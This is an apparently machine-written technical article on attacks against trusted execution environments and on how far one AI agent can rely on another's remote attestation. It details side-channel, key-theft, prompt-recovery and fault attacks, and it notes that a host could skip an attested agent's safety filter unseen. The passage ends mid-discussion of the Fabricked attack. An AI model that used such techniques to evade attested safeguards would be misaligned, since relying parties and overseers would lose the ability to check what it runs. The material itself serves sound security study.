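# Attacks on trusted execution environments and how far one AI party can rely on another's attestation

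## What does an attestation say, and what must be true for it to be believed?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including the machine operator's software. Most TEEs also support remote attestation, in which the processor signs a statement of what code it loaded into the isolated area so that a remote party can check it. Companies that rent cloud servers use attestation to confirm that a server runs the software they chose before they send it data. Two AI parties, whether agents, developers or states, could use it to show each other what they are running.

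Suppose agents A and B are negotiating a sale. Each has a reserve price, the worst price it would accept, and neither wants to reveal it. A short published program would take both prices, report whether a deal is possible, and erase the prices. A has read the source code and found no fault in it. A can safely send its price if B runs that program, but gives away its bargaining position if B runs something else.

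B can say that it runs the program whether or not it does. A copy of the source code is no better, since B can send one program and run another. Testing cannot settle the matter either, because a doctored version could return the right answer every time and secretly keep the prices. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for agents that already run as online services. A developer can advertise a safety filter and then skip or alter it, and users cannot tell. Developers will not open their agents to public inspection, because the prompts are trade secrets, and across many platforms there is no auditor whom everyone trusts. Game theorists have studied what agents could achieve if each could condition its choice on the other's source code (program equilibrium), but that theory assumes that the code each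 agent reads is the code the other runs.

### Terms and products

The standard vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls the party that produces evidence about itself the attester, and the party that decides whether to act on that evidence the relying party. One of its examples is a bank's computer that refuses to deal with any system not known to be in a good state. It also distinguishes trust, which is a choice the relying party makes, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system. In the negotiation, B is the attester and A is the relying party. In many deployments a third role, the verifier, checks the evidence, but one party can fill several roles, and here A checks the evidence itself.

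An enclave is a TEE that protects a single program. A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) is a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. The host is everything outside the TEE that could interfere with it, such as the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the operating system and the BIOS. The measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of the code and configuration loaded into the TEE. The quote is the signed statement that contains the measurement. AMD calls a quote an "attestation report". The attestation key, which the chip maker certifies, is the private key that signs the quote. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the quote to be true.

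Five products account for most of what follows.

- Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX), as Intel (2026) defines it, lets an application run selected code and data in enclaves closed to the operating system and the hypervisor.
- Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect confidential VMs from the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the cloud administrator.
- AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) does the same on AMD's servers, where a small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, manages the keys and signs the quotes.
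- NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends protection to graphics processors (GPUs), and according to researchers whom SecurityWeek quotes, it uses a confidential VM on the main processor as its trust anchor.
- AWS Nitro Enclaves, which Jin and colleagues used for their agents, depend on Amazon's own hypervisor to measure the code and guard the keys, so a relying party has to trust Amazon.

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) places the shift from enclaves to confidential VMs around 2019 and says confidential VMs appealed because they can run an ordinary operating system and unmodified applications. Their TCB is larger, however, because the protected side includes an entire operating system.

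### One attestation from start to finish

The details differ between products. AMD's version is a good one to follow because *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes each stage.

The measuring happens before A has asked for anything. When B's machine starts the confidential VM, the host hands over the initial contents of its memory page by page (a page is 4 kilobytes), and the Secure Processor folds each page into a running hash:

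new hash = SHA-384(old hash, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard function that turns an input of any length into 384 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Each value depends on the one before, so the final hash, called the measurement, changes if the host alters a single byte, puts a page at a different address or loads the pages in a different order. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the VM's firmware, the Linux kernel, the small initial file system, the kernel's command line and the processor's starting state. It does not cover programs the VM later reads from disk or downloads.

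A now chooses a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to B. Software inside the VM creates a new key pair for the conversation and asks the Secure Processor for a quote. The request can include 64 bytes of the software's choosing, which it uses for a hash of A's nonce together with the new public key. The request travels over an encrypted channel, so the host can block it but not read or change it.

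The Secure Processor then assembles the quote, which is about a kilobyte long. It contains the measurement, the 64 bytes, the firmware and microcode versions, usually a chip identifier, and a set of flags. One flag shows whether the VM permits debugging, which would let the host read the VM's memory. The Secure Processor signs all of this with the attestation key, which it derives from secrets that AMD fuses into each chip.

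A first checks where the quote came from. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the attestation key of B's chip. A follows this chain up to a copy of the root certificate that it already holds, because an impostor could supply a fake one over the network during the check. A also consults AMD's list of revoked certificates and then checks the signature on the quote itself. If these checks pass, they show only that a genuine AMD chip produced the quote for some program, and A has not yet checked which one.

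A then checks the quote's contents. The 64 bytes must match A's nonce and the public key B presented, or the quote may be old or belong to a different conversation. The firmware must be no older than the oldest version A accepts, and debugging must be off. Finally, A compares the measurement with one it has computed itself from the published code. The two match only if A's build of the source produces exactly the bytes that B loaded. A timestamp in a compiled file, or a library whose version isn't fixed, is enough to change the hash, so the program's publisher must make the build reproducible byte for byte.

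If everything matches, A encrypts its reserve price to the public key in the quote. Only the VM holds the matching private key. If B wants the same assurance about A, they repeat the procedure with the roles reversed.

Producing a TDX quote takes more steps. According to Intel's white paper on TDX, a software module that Intel supplies and signs takes the measurements, and the processor puts them in a report that only the same machine can authenticate. An SGX enclave called the quoting enclave checks the report and signs it with the attestation key. Another enclave certifies that key, under a chain of certificates that leads up to Intel. A party that relies on a TDX quote therefore also relies on SGX.

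Jin and colleagues tested the checks on a working agent. They altered a line of the published filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the quote in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100, and verification caught every change. Producing a quote took about 98 milliseconds and checking one took about 5. The trials tested the hashes and signatures, which were not in doubt, but assumed that Amazon's platform measures code accurately and keeps its keys secret.

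### The five assumptions

For a quote to tell A what B is running, five things must hold. A valid quote does not show whether they do.

1. Only genuine chips hold certified signing keys. A signature shows that somebody used a private key. If B had a copy of a certified key outside any chip, it could sign the published program's measurement while running whatever it liked, and all of A's checks would pass. The assumption covers the chip maker's conduct too, since AMD and Intel guard the root keys and decide which other keys to certify.

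2. The chip isolates and measures correctly. The hash must describe what the chip really loaded, and afterwards the host must be unable to read or change it. Reading alone would be enough to hurt A: if B's host can see into the VM's memory, B learns the reserve price even though the program is honest. Designers of attestation software usually start from this assumption. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, are open about it, and list among their premises that nobody can make a TEE sign false measurements and that the makers' certificates are sound.

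3. What was measured is still what runs. The measurement dates from launch, which may have been weeks ago. Between the moment of measuring and the moment of reliance lies a gap, known in security as time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU), in which the VM can load new code or an intruder can take it over. Thijsman and colleagues distinguish four levels that an attestation might cover: the hardware, the firmware, the operating system's kernel, and all the remaining software. In their most basic form, they find, deployed attestations concentrate on hardware and firmware and vouch only for the state at launch. Designers can narrow the gap by having each layer hash the next before starting it, and TDX provides extra registers for such later measurements.

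4. The measured machine is the one at the other end. The nonce shows that a quote is recent. It does not show which machine produced it. If the software fails to tie the conversation's key to the quote, B can pass A's nonce to some other computer that does run the published program and hand back that computer's genuine quote, which is called a relay attack. Even a well-tied quote leaves the machine's whereabouts open. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that quotes from confidential VMs carry no information about who operates the hardware.

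5. The measured code is known to the relying party and determines conduct. A hash identifies a program without describing what it does. As Asad and colleagues note, the chip will faithfully report the measurement of an image with a back door in it, and will not reveal the back door. A has to have the source, and to have understood it. The behaviour A cares about must also come from that source. In the system that Jin and colleagues built, the quote fixes the safety filter, while the developer's private agent enters after the measurement as a secret input and calls language models on outside servers. They warn against advertising the result as proof of safety.

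A can do a lot to control which code it accepts and to tie the quote to the conversation. It can do little to make sure the keys and the isolation are sound, beyond applying the minimum firmware version and the revocation list. For the rest it has to trust the makers, so exactly what they promise matters.

### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD both design against a hostile host. AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP (2020) classes the BIOS, the hypervisor, device drivers, attached devices and other virtual machines as "fully untrusted", meaning they may be malicious and working together. For the two earlier versions, AMD had assumed that the hypervisor might contain bugs but was not malicious. Google's review of Intel's TDX 1.5 lists much the same adversaries.

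A hostile hypervisor decides which physical memory the VM gets, can pause and snapshot the VM, and controls the devices the VM uses. Encryption keeps it from reading the VM's memory, but it might still replace an encrypted page with an older copy. Under SEV-SNP's memory freshness rule, a VM that reads a private page must get either the value it last wrote there or an error. AMD promises this against software attacks. The table shows which attacks each of the two makers claims to protect against.

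| Attack | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Host software reads or rewrites the VM's private memory | Defended | Defended |
| Host refuses to run the VM | Not defended | Not defended |
| Host infers secrets from the VM's cache use | Left largely to the VM's own software | Left largely to the VM's own software |
| Attacker removes the memory chips and reads them offline | Defended | Defended |
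| Attacker reads or alters traffic on the live memory bus | Out of scope | Limited confidentiality, no protection against replay |

The third row concerns side channels, which leak secrets through timing, memory traffic or other effects of a computation. AMD offers some optional protections, but expects programmers to write sensitive code so that its memory access pattern does not depend on the secret.

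"Out of scope" in the last row simplifies Intel's position. Intel's 2026 paper on memory protection rates confidentiality against physical attackers as partial. Confidentiality holds against someone who sees the encrypted memory once, such as a thief who pulls out the chips. It weakens against someone who watches the memory change, because the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. An optional mode adds a partial defence against tampering, but the processor does not detect a physical attacker putting back old contents in either mode.

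Both companies have restated these limits in response to research on interposers, circuit boards that sit between a memory module and its slot. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's out-of-scope statement unchanged for its newer servers. The industry's shared definition, in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), is broader. It counts snooping on the memory bus among the basic physical attacks that the technology should address, though the degree of protection varies by product. A relying party should rely on the makers' narrower statements.

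The exclusion makes sense for the customer the makers had in mind. A business that rents a confidential VM worries about bugs in the cloud company's software and about rogue administrators, but can fairly expect the company not to open its own servers and attach probes. Asad and colleagues describe this as trusting the company as the physical host while distrusting it as the operator of the hypervisor. AMD adds that attacks on a running machine's memory bus are very complex and need considerable local access and resources.

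A's position is different because B's server may stand in B's own building. Under the threat model, A must then trust B not to open the case, although B has the most to gain from opening it. In its notice on interposers, Intel advises relying parties to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected. Intel also lists a TDX document, dated December 2025, on Platform Ownership Endorsement, a scheme that lets a remote party establish who physically controls a machine. With such an endorsement, A could insist that B run its program on a server belonging to a cloud company they both trust. This would bring back a trusted third party, but only to guard the hardware.

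## How can an attacker who controls only the host's software read secrets from inside?

Encryption and access checks stop the host from reading a TEE's memory, but the protected program still runs on the same cores as the host's software and shares caches and a power supply with it. The host also decides when the program runs and which physical memory it gets. Much of what the program does therefore has side effects that the host can measure, and the host can interrupt the program almost at will to take a measurement. Wilke (2025) notes in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* that this control makes the signal much less noisy than in older attacks between ordinary users of one machine.

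### Key bits from addresses alone

Suppose the host sees no data at all, only which addresses the program touches. That can be enough to find an encryption key. Some implementations of AES, the standard encryption algorithm, save time with a table of 256 four-byte entries. For each byte of the message, the program computes

table index = message byte XOR key byte

and looks up that entry. (XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.) Caches hold memory in lines of 64 bytes, so the table fills 16 lines of 16 entries each, and the first four bits of the index determine the line.

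Suppose the host knows that the message byte is 0101 1100 and sees the program touch line 6 (0110 in binary), counting from 0. Since 0101 XOR 0110 = 0011, the key byte must begin with 0011, which leaves 16 of 256 possible values. Repeating this for all 16 bytes of a 128-bit key reveals 64 of its bits, and the host can learn the rest from later rounds of the algorithm.

In a real trace, one encryption makes dozens of lookups in the same table, and by chance these touch most of the other lines too. The host therefore has to watch many encryptions and look for the line that the program touches every time. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) did this to a confidential VM under Intel TDX to recover the first key byte. Their best method used 100 encryptions for each value of the message byte, took about 89 milliseconds, and succeeded in all 1,000 runs. OpenSSL, the cryptographic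 library they attacked, disables the table version by default, but researchers still use that version as a benchmark.

### How the host watches a running program

The coarsest method uses page tables, which record where each 4-kilobyte page of memory is. The host makes a page unavailable. When the program next accesses it, the processor stops the program and reports the page's address to the host, which notes the address, restores the page and lets the program continue. The host gets an exact record of which pages the program accessed, in order. Researchers call this a page-fault or controlled-channel attack.

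Intel tried to close this channel in TDX by letting only its own trusted module edit the page tables. But the module accepts host commands to block and unblock ranges of memory, which hosts need for tasks such as moving a running VM to another machine. Hornetz and colleagues used those commands to get the same record of pages. TDX has no setting that turns the commands off, even for a VM that will never move.

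A host can find which parts of a page a VM is using by timing the cache. A TDX host that reads the VM's memory gets only zeros, but Hornetz and colleagues found that the read takes longer if the VM has recently used that cache line. Reading an untouched line took about 350 clock cycles. On one of the three chips they tested, reading a line that the VM had read took at least 150 cycles more, and reading one it had written took longer still. They could trace memory accesses to within 64 bytes by blocking pages to stop the VM at the right moment and then probing the cache.

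Single-stepping gives finer detail. The host sets the processor's timer to such a short interval that the program executes one instruction between interruptions, which reveals the program's path through its code. Wilke demonstrated this on SEV-SNP and then on TDX, where Intel had built in a defence. When the TDX module detects suspicious interruptions, it switches to a prevention mode that makes the number of instructions between interruptions unpredictable. Wilke found a flaw in the detector that kept this mode from starting.

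*TDXdown* (2024) explains that the prevention mode itself leaves a trace in the cache each time it re-enters the VM. By counting these traces, an attacker learns how many instructions the VM has executed, which was enough to attack the cryptographic library wolfSSL. Intel then improved the defence in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module and stopped every single-stepping attack known at the time. *TDXploit* (2025) brought single-stepping back with an accuracy above 99.99%, higher than attackers had achieved with no defence in place. The attacker uses a second confidential VM to work out the defence's internal state and predict its behaviour.

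The host can also learn secrets from performance counters, which tally events inside the processor. TDX switches them off for the thread running the VM. But a physical core can run two threads at once, and Rauscher, Weissteiner and Gruss (2026), in *TELESCOPE*, found eight counters on a recent Intel design that cover both. They read the counters from the neighbouring thread and recovered a 2048-bit RSA private key from a VM, with an average error of less than one bit. Power readings can leak keys as well. In a notice on an attack that extracted AES key bytes from its confidential VMs, AMD says that SEV-SNP has an option to deny the host those readings.

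### Watching encrypted memory change

Programmers can defend against most of these methods with constant-time code, which runs the same instructions and touches the same addresses whatever the secret is. Ciphertext side channels get around that defence. They exploit deterministic encryption, under which repeated data at one address gives repeated ciphertext. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, write the scheme as

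ciphertext = P(value XOR m) XOR m, where m = T(address)

P is the encryption function, and T computes a mask from the address. Both stay the same between writes to the same address, so a host that sees the same ciphertext there twice knows the program wrote the same value twice.

A constant-time program might process a secret key one bit at a time. At each step it writes two numbers back to memory, swapping them if the key bit is 1 and leaving them in place if it is 0. The instructions and addresses are the same either way. But a 0 rewrites each location with the value it already held, so the two ciphertexts change only when the bit is 1, and the host can read the bit by checking whether they changed.

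SGX and TDX stop host software from reading the ciphertext, but SEV-SNP was designed only to stop the host from writing it, so the host could still read it. In 2021 AMD issued a bulletin on CipherLeaks, the first attack to exploit this, and Wilke describes later attacks that took keys from state-of-the-art constant-time code. AMD's remedy, according to its notice *SNPeek*, is ciphertext hiding, a feature of its Zen 5 processors that withholds the ciphertext from host software. The notice also lists a Zen 5 feature that protects the performance counters. Older EPYC servers lack both features. A flag in the SEV-SNP quote shows whether ciphertext hiding is on, so A can insist on it. Ciphertext hiding does not protect against a probe on the memory bus. The Hacker News reported in *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack Extracts Secrets from Intel and AMD* (2025) that the physical attack TEE.fail works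 even with hiding enabled.

### How attackers stole attestation keys

The methods so far reveal a secret only if the program's behaviour depends on it, but transient execution attacks can also read data that the program merely holds. To save time, a processor starts executing instructions before it has checked whether they should run. It discards the result if an instruction should not have run or had no permission to read its data. By then the instruction has changed the cache, and the attacker recovers the data from those changes.

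Attackers used this technique and a related hardware bug against SGX in the four cases below. Intel has since issued fixes for all of them.

| Attack | Intel chips | What it extracted | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Skylake and its close successors | Enclave memory, including the attestation key | Microcode that clears the innermost cache on leaving an enclave; later, new hardware |
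| SGAxe (2020) | Skylake-family chips, with the Foreshadow fixes installed | The attestation key | Microcode and new attestation keys |
| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Ice Lake generation, including servers | Enclave data, including attestation keys | Microcode and changes to Intel's SGX software |
| Downfall (2023) | Skylake to Tiger Lake, including Ice Lake servers | Keys and other data across several boundaries, SGX's among them | Microcode, which slows some programs considerably |

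In ÆPIC Leak, part of the processor's interrupt controller returned leftover data when the host read it, so the attack did not need transient execution. Attestation also took time to reflect the fixes. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable machines still passed as trusted months after the 2022 disclosures.

If B's host learns A's reserve price, A loses one negotiation. Stealing an attestation key does more damage, because B can then forge a quote for any program on any computer. A can no longer believe any quote signed with that key, even though the attacker has only read memory and has changed nothing inside a TEE.

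SGX was vulnerable to this because its quoting enclave runs on the main processor and shares caches with the host. TDX has the same weakness because an SGX enclave signs TDX's quotes. AMD's design is safer in this respect because the attestation key stays in the separate Secure Processor. The ciphertext attacks took keys from inside VMs but did not reach the attestation key.

A host that recovers the VM's private key for the conversation can also decrypt A's price or impersonate the program to A, while the quote remains genuine. Rauscher and colleagues recovered an RSA key from a VM running Mbed TLS, a library for secure connections.

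They also revived transient-execution attacks against TDX. One of their counters includes instructions that the processor started and then discarded, giving the attacker a new way to read out the discarded work. They found the kernel's location in less than two seconds and read the VM's memory at 52.6 bits per second. At that rate, copying a 256-bit key takes about five seconds once the attacker knows where it is, while copying a gigabyte of model weights would take almost five years.

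### Leaks of prompts and models

Large weight files are safer from such slow channels than keys are. Prompts are short, and researchers have recovered them almost word for word.

Hornetz and colleagues attacked the tokenizer, the part of a language model's software that splits text into the numbered fragments (tokens) the model processes. The tokenizer looks up each fragment in a table, so the memory addresses it accesses depend on the text. The attackers first sent the service thousands of their own prompts to find where each table entry sat in memory. This took about six hours, and the resulting map stays valid until the program restarts. They then recorded the tokenizing of 500 questions, once each, and used another language model to clean up the results. For Llama 3.2, the recovered text was 91.5% similar to the original on average, and they recovered 287 questions perfectly. For Gemma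 3, the figures were 94.2% and 316. In a second test, with made-up personal profiles, they recovered full credit card details from 79.2% of the Llama prompts and 93.6% of the Gemma prompts.

Running the model on a protected GPU doesn't prevent this, because the tokenizer normally runs on the main processor. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the confidential VM also holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to an NVIDIA GPU, and helps negotiate the keys that encrypt the traffic between them. They conclude that any compromise of the VM undermines the GPU's protection.

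*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) recovered both prompts and responses from the model's own computation. Some serving software skips neurons that are inactive for a given input, so the weights it reads depend on the text. The attackers used page faults to see which of 100 first-layer neurons each token activated. They ran their own copy of the model to suggest likely next words, and kept the first one that would have produced the same pattern. The recovered text scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap in which 1 is a perfect match. The monitoring slowed the service by 3.7% to 7.2%. Unlike the tokenizer attack, this one requires no access to the service as a user, but the model must run on the main processor, the software must skip inactive neurons, and the attacker must have the base model's weights. The attack still worked when the model had a private fine-tuning layer,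 although the attackers then had to watch 400 neurons.

The evidence on stolen models is weaker. Yuan and colleagues used ciphertext side channels to copy the behavior of neural networks protected by AMD's TEE, without recovering the original weights. They trained a second network to turn a record of repeated ciphertexts into weights for a substitute model, and most substitutes reached 77% to 97% accuracy. However, most tests had only two classes, such as two handwritten digits, where guessing already gets 50%, and a simple substitute for a ten-class network reached only 68% to 73%. For the mid-sized networks, the researchers simulated the recordings because the attack tool did not run with current AMD firmware. Ciphertext hiding would also keep the host's software from reading the ciphertexts this attack needs.

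*DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovers a network's design, meaning the number, type and settings of its layers. The attack single-steps SGX enclaves and times each instruction. With three common software libraries, its accuracy was 93.6% to 97.3%. Recovering the design could expose a trade secret and make later attacks easier, but the design does not include what the network learned in training. None of these experiments copied the original weights of a large language model.

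### Can an AI workload run in constant time?

The chip makers issue microcode when their hardware exposes data directly, as it did in the four SGX attacks, but they consider it the programmer's job to prevent leaks through a program's own behaviour. Intel says in its notice *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can prevent the tokenizer attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD responded similarly to SNPeek, calling it out of scope and recommending constant-time algorithms. It gave the same response in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* to an attack through the controls that divide cache between programs.

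This advice is reasonable for the core of a language model, because matrix multiplication performs the same steps on the same addresses whatever the numbers are. The exceptions are optimizations such as skipping inactive neurons, and some activation functions in popular machine-learning libraries whose memory accesses depend on the input. An operator can avoid these, but the model will run somewhat slower.

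The tokenizer is harder to protect because it works almost entirely by table lookups. The standard remedy is oblivious RAM (ORAM), which stores data so that the addresses a program accesses don't reveal which items it is using. Hornetz and colleagues found that an oblivious table made token lookups 53 to 369 times slower, although each lookup still took only microseconds. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OTRO*, tested a tuned version of a common ORAM design in a complete tokenizer. The tokenizer ran about 19 times slower than normal, which on average tripled the wait for the model's first word.

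Lee and colleagues then removed almost all of the delay. They keep the table in a secret shuffled order, so each lookup goes to a random-looking place. If the program needs an item again, it reads the item from a small private store and makes a dummy lookup in the table to hide the repeat. The table needs a slow reshuffle after a certain number of lookups, but a tokenizer's tables never change, so the system can keep several shuffled copies and reshuffle one while it uses the others. The GPU also starts on the first part of a prompt while the main processor tokenizes the next. On an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, three of the four models tested matched the unprotected tokenizer's time to first token on prompts of realistic length. The host can still see how long a prompt is.

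So a language model can come close to constant time after specialist work on each part that leaks. An agent is a much larger problem because it also parses documents, searches files and runs tools, and all of this code behaves differently depending on what it reads. Wilke considers constant-time code feasible for small applications and cryptographic libraries but infeasible for all the software in a confidential VM, and adds that even specialists have repeatedly got it wrong.

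Hornetz and colleagues suggest that a program inside the VM could instead watch for signs of an attack, such as an unusual number of page faults. But one of their cache methods causes none, and Jo and colleagues designed theirs to cause few.

The price-comparison program from the negotiation is much easier to protect. It handles two numbers, and its author can write the comparison without a branch or table lookup that depends on either. A can check for such branches and lookups in the published source and in the cryptographic library that protects the connection. A should assume that a determined host could read some of any confidential text it sends to an agent that B hosts.

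## How can such an attacker change what runs inside?

If B's host reads A's reserve price, A loses a secret, but the program still runs as written. A host that can alter the program's memory or arithmetic can make it report that no deal is possible when one is, or skip the step that erases the prices. The quote would not reveal this, because the measurement describes the bytes that the chip loaded at launch, which were correct. Constant-time code does not help either, because it hides what a program is doing but does not ensure that the processor does it correctly.

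A fault attack makes the hardware compute or store something wrong. Attackers traditionally needed physical access to the chip, for example to heat it or aim a laser at it. But the host's software controls many of the processor's settings, and some of them can cause faults too.

### Wrong multiplications

A processor needs a certain voltage to work correctly at a given speed. Intel's Core processors had an undocumented control that let privileged software lower the voltage, which saves power. *Plundervolt* (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, 2019) used this control against SGX by briefly lowering the voltage while an enclave was running, typically by 100 to 260 millivolts. Too large a drop crashed the machine, but a slightly smaller one made some multiplications come out wrong while everything else, including addition, worked. The order of the numbers mattered, since 524,288 × 4 could come out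 wrong but 4 × 524,288 never did. SGX's memory encryption and tamper checks didn't catch these errors because they arose inside the processor, before the result reached memory.

One wrong number can be enough to reveal an RSA private key. The public key contains a large number n, the product of two secret primes p and q, and anyone who can split n into p and q can work out the private key. To save time, many programs compute a signature in two halves, one using remainders after division by p and the other using remainders after division by q, and then combine them. Suppose a fault spoils only the half that uses p. The correct signature S and the faulty signature S′ still leave the same remainder when divided by q, so their difference is a multiple of q but not of p. The attacker then computes

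q = gcd(S − S′, n)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer finds almost instantly. In a toy case with n = 77, the correct signature might be 16 and the faulty one 60. They differ by 44, and the greatest common divisor of 44 and 77 is 11, one of the two primes. Murdock and colleagues recovered a 2048-bit key from an SGX enclave with a single faulty result. They also recovered a 128-bit AES key in a couple of minutes, using a different calculation.

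The same faults could change an enclave's decisions. The researchers wrote an enclave that approves a program only if the program's author is on a list. The code finds each entry by multiplying its number by the size of an entry. When a fault made the product wrong, the enclave read memory outside itself, where the host had placed a false entry, and approved an author who was not on the list. With about 530,000 entries, a usable fault almost always came within 100 calls. The test enclave revealed which entry it was checking, which a real attacker would have to learn through a side channel. The enclave's code had no bug, and its measurement would have been correct.

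The Hacker News reported in December 2019 that Intel had fixed the flaw with microcode and BIOS updates that lock the voltage to its default. Intel also added the state of the voltage control to SGX's attestation, so a relying party is warned about machines that leave it open. The attack is now mainly of historical interest, but Murdock and colleagues called the fix ad hoc, because other power and clock controls might allow the same kind of attack and Intel would have to find and disable each one.

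### Lost writes

*CacheWarp* (Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues, 2023) showed that the host could use a single processor instruction to break SEV-SNP's memory freshness rule and make a VM read out-of-date data.

When a VM writes to memory, the new value goes into the cache first, and the processor copies it to main memory later. The instruction empties the cache without copying anything. Any value that has not yet reached main memory disappears, and the VM carries on with the old one. For instance, if a program has just changed a variable from "allowed" to "denied", the host can restore "allowed". Intel's processors block the instruction when SGX is on, but AMD's did not block it for SEV-SNP.

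The researchers interrupted a VM while it was signing and discarded some of its writes, which produced the faulty signature needed to calculate its RSA private key. They recovered the full key within six seconds. They also logged in to a VM's SSH server (the standard service for remote logins) without credentials and then gained administrator rights. They built both attacks on SEV-ES, SEV-SNP's predecessor, where timing the interruptions was easier, and argued that the attacks would also work on SEV-SNP because it has the same flaw. AMD fixed the flaw (CVE-2023-20592) with microcode and firmware for its Zen 3 servers. Zen 4 processors do not have it.

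### A shifted stack pointer

*StackWarp*, published by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues in January 2026, describes a fault attack that also works on newer AMD processors. The attack involves the stack, the part of memory where a program keeps temporary values and the addresses to return to when each function finishes. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. Programs move this pointer constantly, so the processor saves some work by using a circuit called the stack engine to keep a running total of the movements.

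An undocumented control bit turns the stack engine on and off. Two threads on the same core share the engine, and AMD's processors fail to synchronize the switch between them. When the host flips the bit from one thread while the VM is using its stack on the other, the VM's data still reaches memory, but its stack pointer doesn't move. When the host flips the bit back, the processor applies all the missed movement at once. With careful timing, the host can shift the VM's stack pointer by a chosen distance of up to 640 bytes in either direction.

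In the SSH attack, the host bypassed the password comparison. Normally, one function fetches the stored password hash and returns it to a second function, which compares it with the hash of the typed password and returns yes or no to the login code. The host shifted the pointer just before the first function finished, so that function returned straight to the login code. The value it returned was nonzero, which the login code treats as a yes, so the login was accepted.

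| Target | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 signing with Intel's cryptographic library | Full private key from one faulty signature | 49 of 100, averaging under 0.1 seconds per attempt |
| SSH server | Login without the password | 7 of 10, each within 8 seconds |
| sudo, the Linux command for running programs as administrator | Administrator rights for an ordinary user | 16 of 20, each within 8 seconds |
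| Linux kernel | The attacker's choice of code runs in the kernel | 10 of 10 |

None of the failed attempts in the first three rows crashed the VM, so a host could try again. A successful login followed by the sudo attack gives the host complete control of an SEV-SNP VM. The kernel result is weaker evidence than its perfect score suggests, because the researchers obtained it on a Ryzen processor that they list as unsuitable for SEV.

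Much of an AI agent's code also depends on yes-or-no checks. A safety filter like the one Jin and colleagues measured in their agent determines whether the program blocks an answer. A host with this power could try to skip the filter as it skipped the password comparison, and the quote would still contain the filter's correct measurement. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

Programmers can make such attacks harder. A program that verifies each signature before releasing it will catch the faulty one, and for RSA this check takes little computation. AMD's processors can also keep a second copy of each return address and stop the program if the two differ. That would block the kernel attack, but not the sudo attack, which changes a stored value rather than a return address.

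Zhang and colleagues reported the flaw on 24 March 2025. According to AMD's notice, *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* (CVE-2025-29943), the company released microcode on 14 July 2025 and BIOS packages between June and December. The researchers found the synchronization bug in every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD lists its first two generations of EPYC servers as unaffected, probably because the notice concerns SEV-SNP, which began with the third generation (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026).

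AMD rates the flaw's severity as low on one of the two scales it uses, partly because the attacker needs administrator privileges on the host. That requirement lowers the risk for an ordinary server, but SEV-SNP exists to withstand an attacker with those privileges. AMD also scored the flaw as causing no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers extracted a private key. A relying party should judge an attack by what it achieved and disregard the score.

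### A table that never reached memory

The attacks described so far interfere with a program after it has launched correctly. Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, acts earlier, while the server is still setting up SEV-SNP.

SEV-SNP depends on a table in main memory that records who owns each page. The hardware checks every memory access against the table and blocks forbidden ones, such as a write by the host to a VM's page. The AMD Secure Processor fills in the table when SEV-SNP starts. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) describes a way to stop those writes from reaching the table.

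An AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by an interconnect called Infinity Fabric, which sends each memory request to main memory or to a device such as a network card. During startup, the Secure Processor sets the routes to main memory, and the BIOS sets the routes to devices. The BIOS should then have the Secure Processor lock the routes. AMD's design treats the BIOS as untrusted, but the Secure Processor's firmware never checked that the routes were locked.

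The researchers installed a BIOS that left out the request. The host could then define a device route covering the addresses of the ownership table. Accesses to main memory should normally follow the memory routes, but for accesses from the Secure Processor, the fabric checked the device routes first. It sent the Secure Processor's writes to an address with no device behind it and discarded them. Initialization finished without an error, so the Secure Processor reported that SEV-SNP was ready, while the table in memory still held whatever the host had put there. The table also governs access to its own memory, so the host could give itself permission to edit the table from then on.

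Schlüter and colleagues used this in two ways, both involving the page where the Secure Processor keeps its records about a VM. The ownership table is supposed to stop the host from writing to that page.

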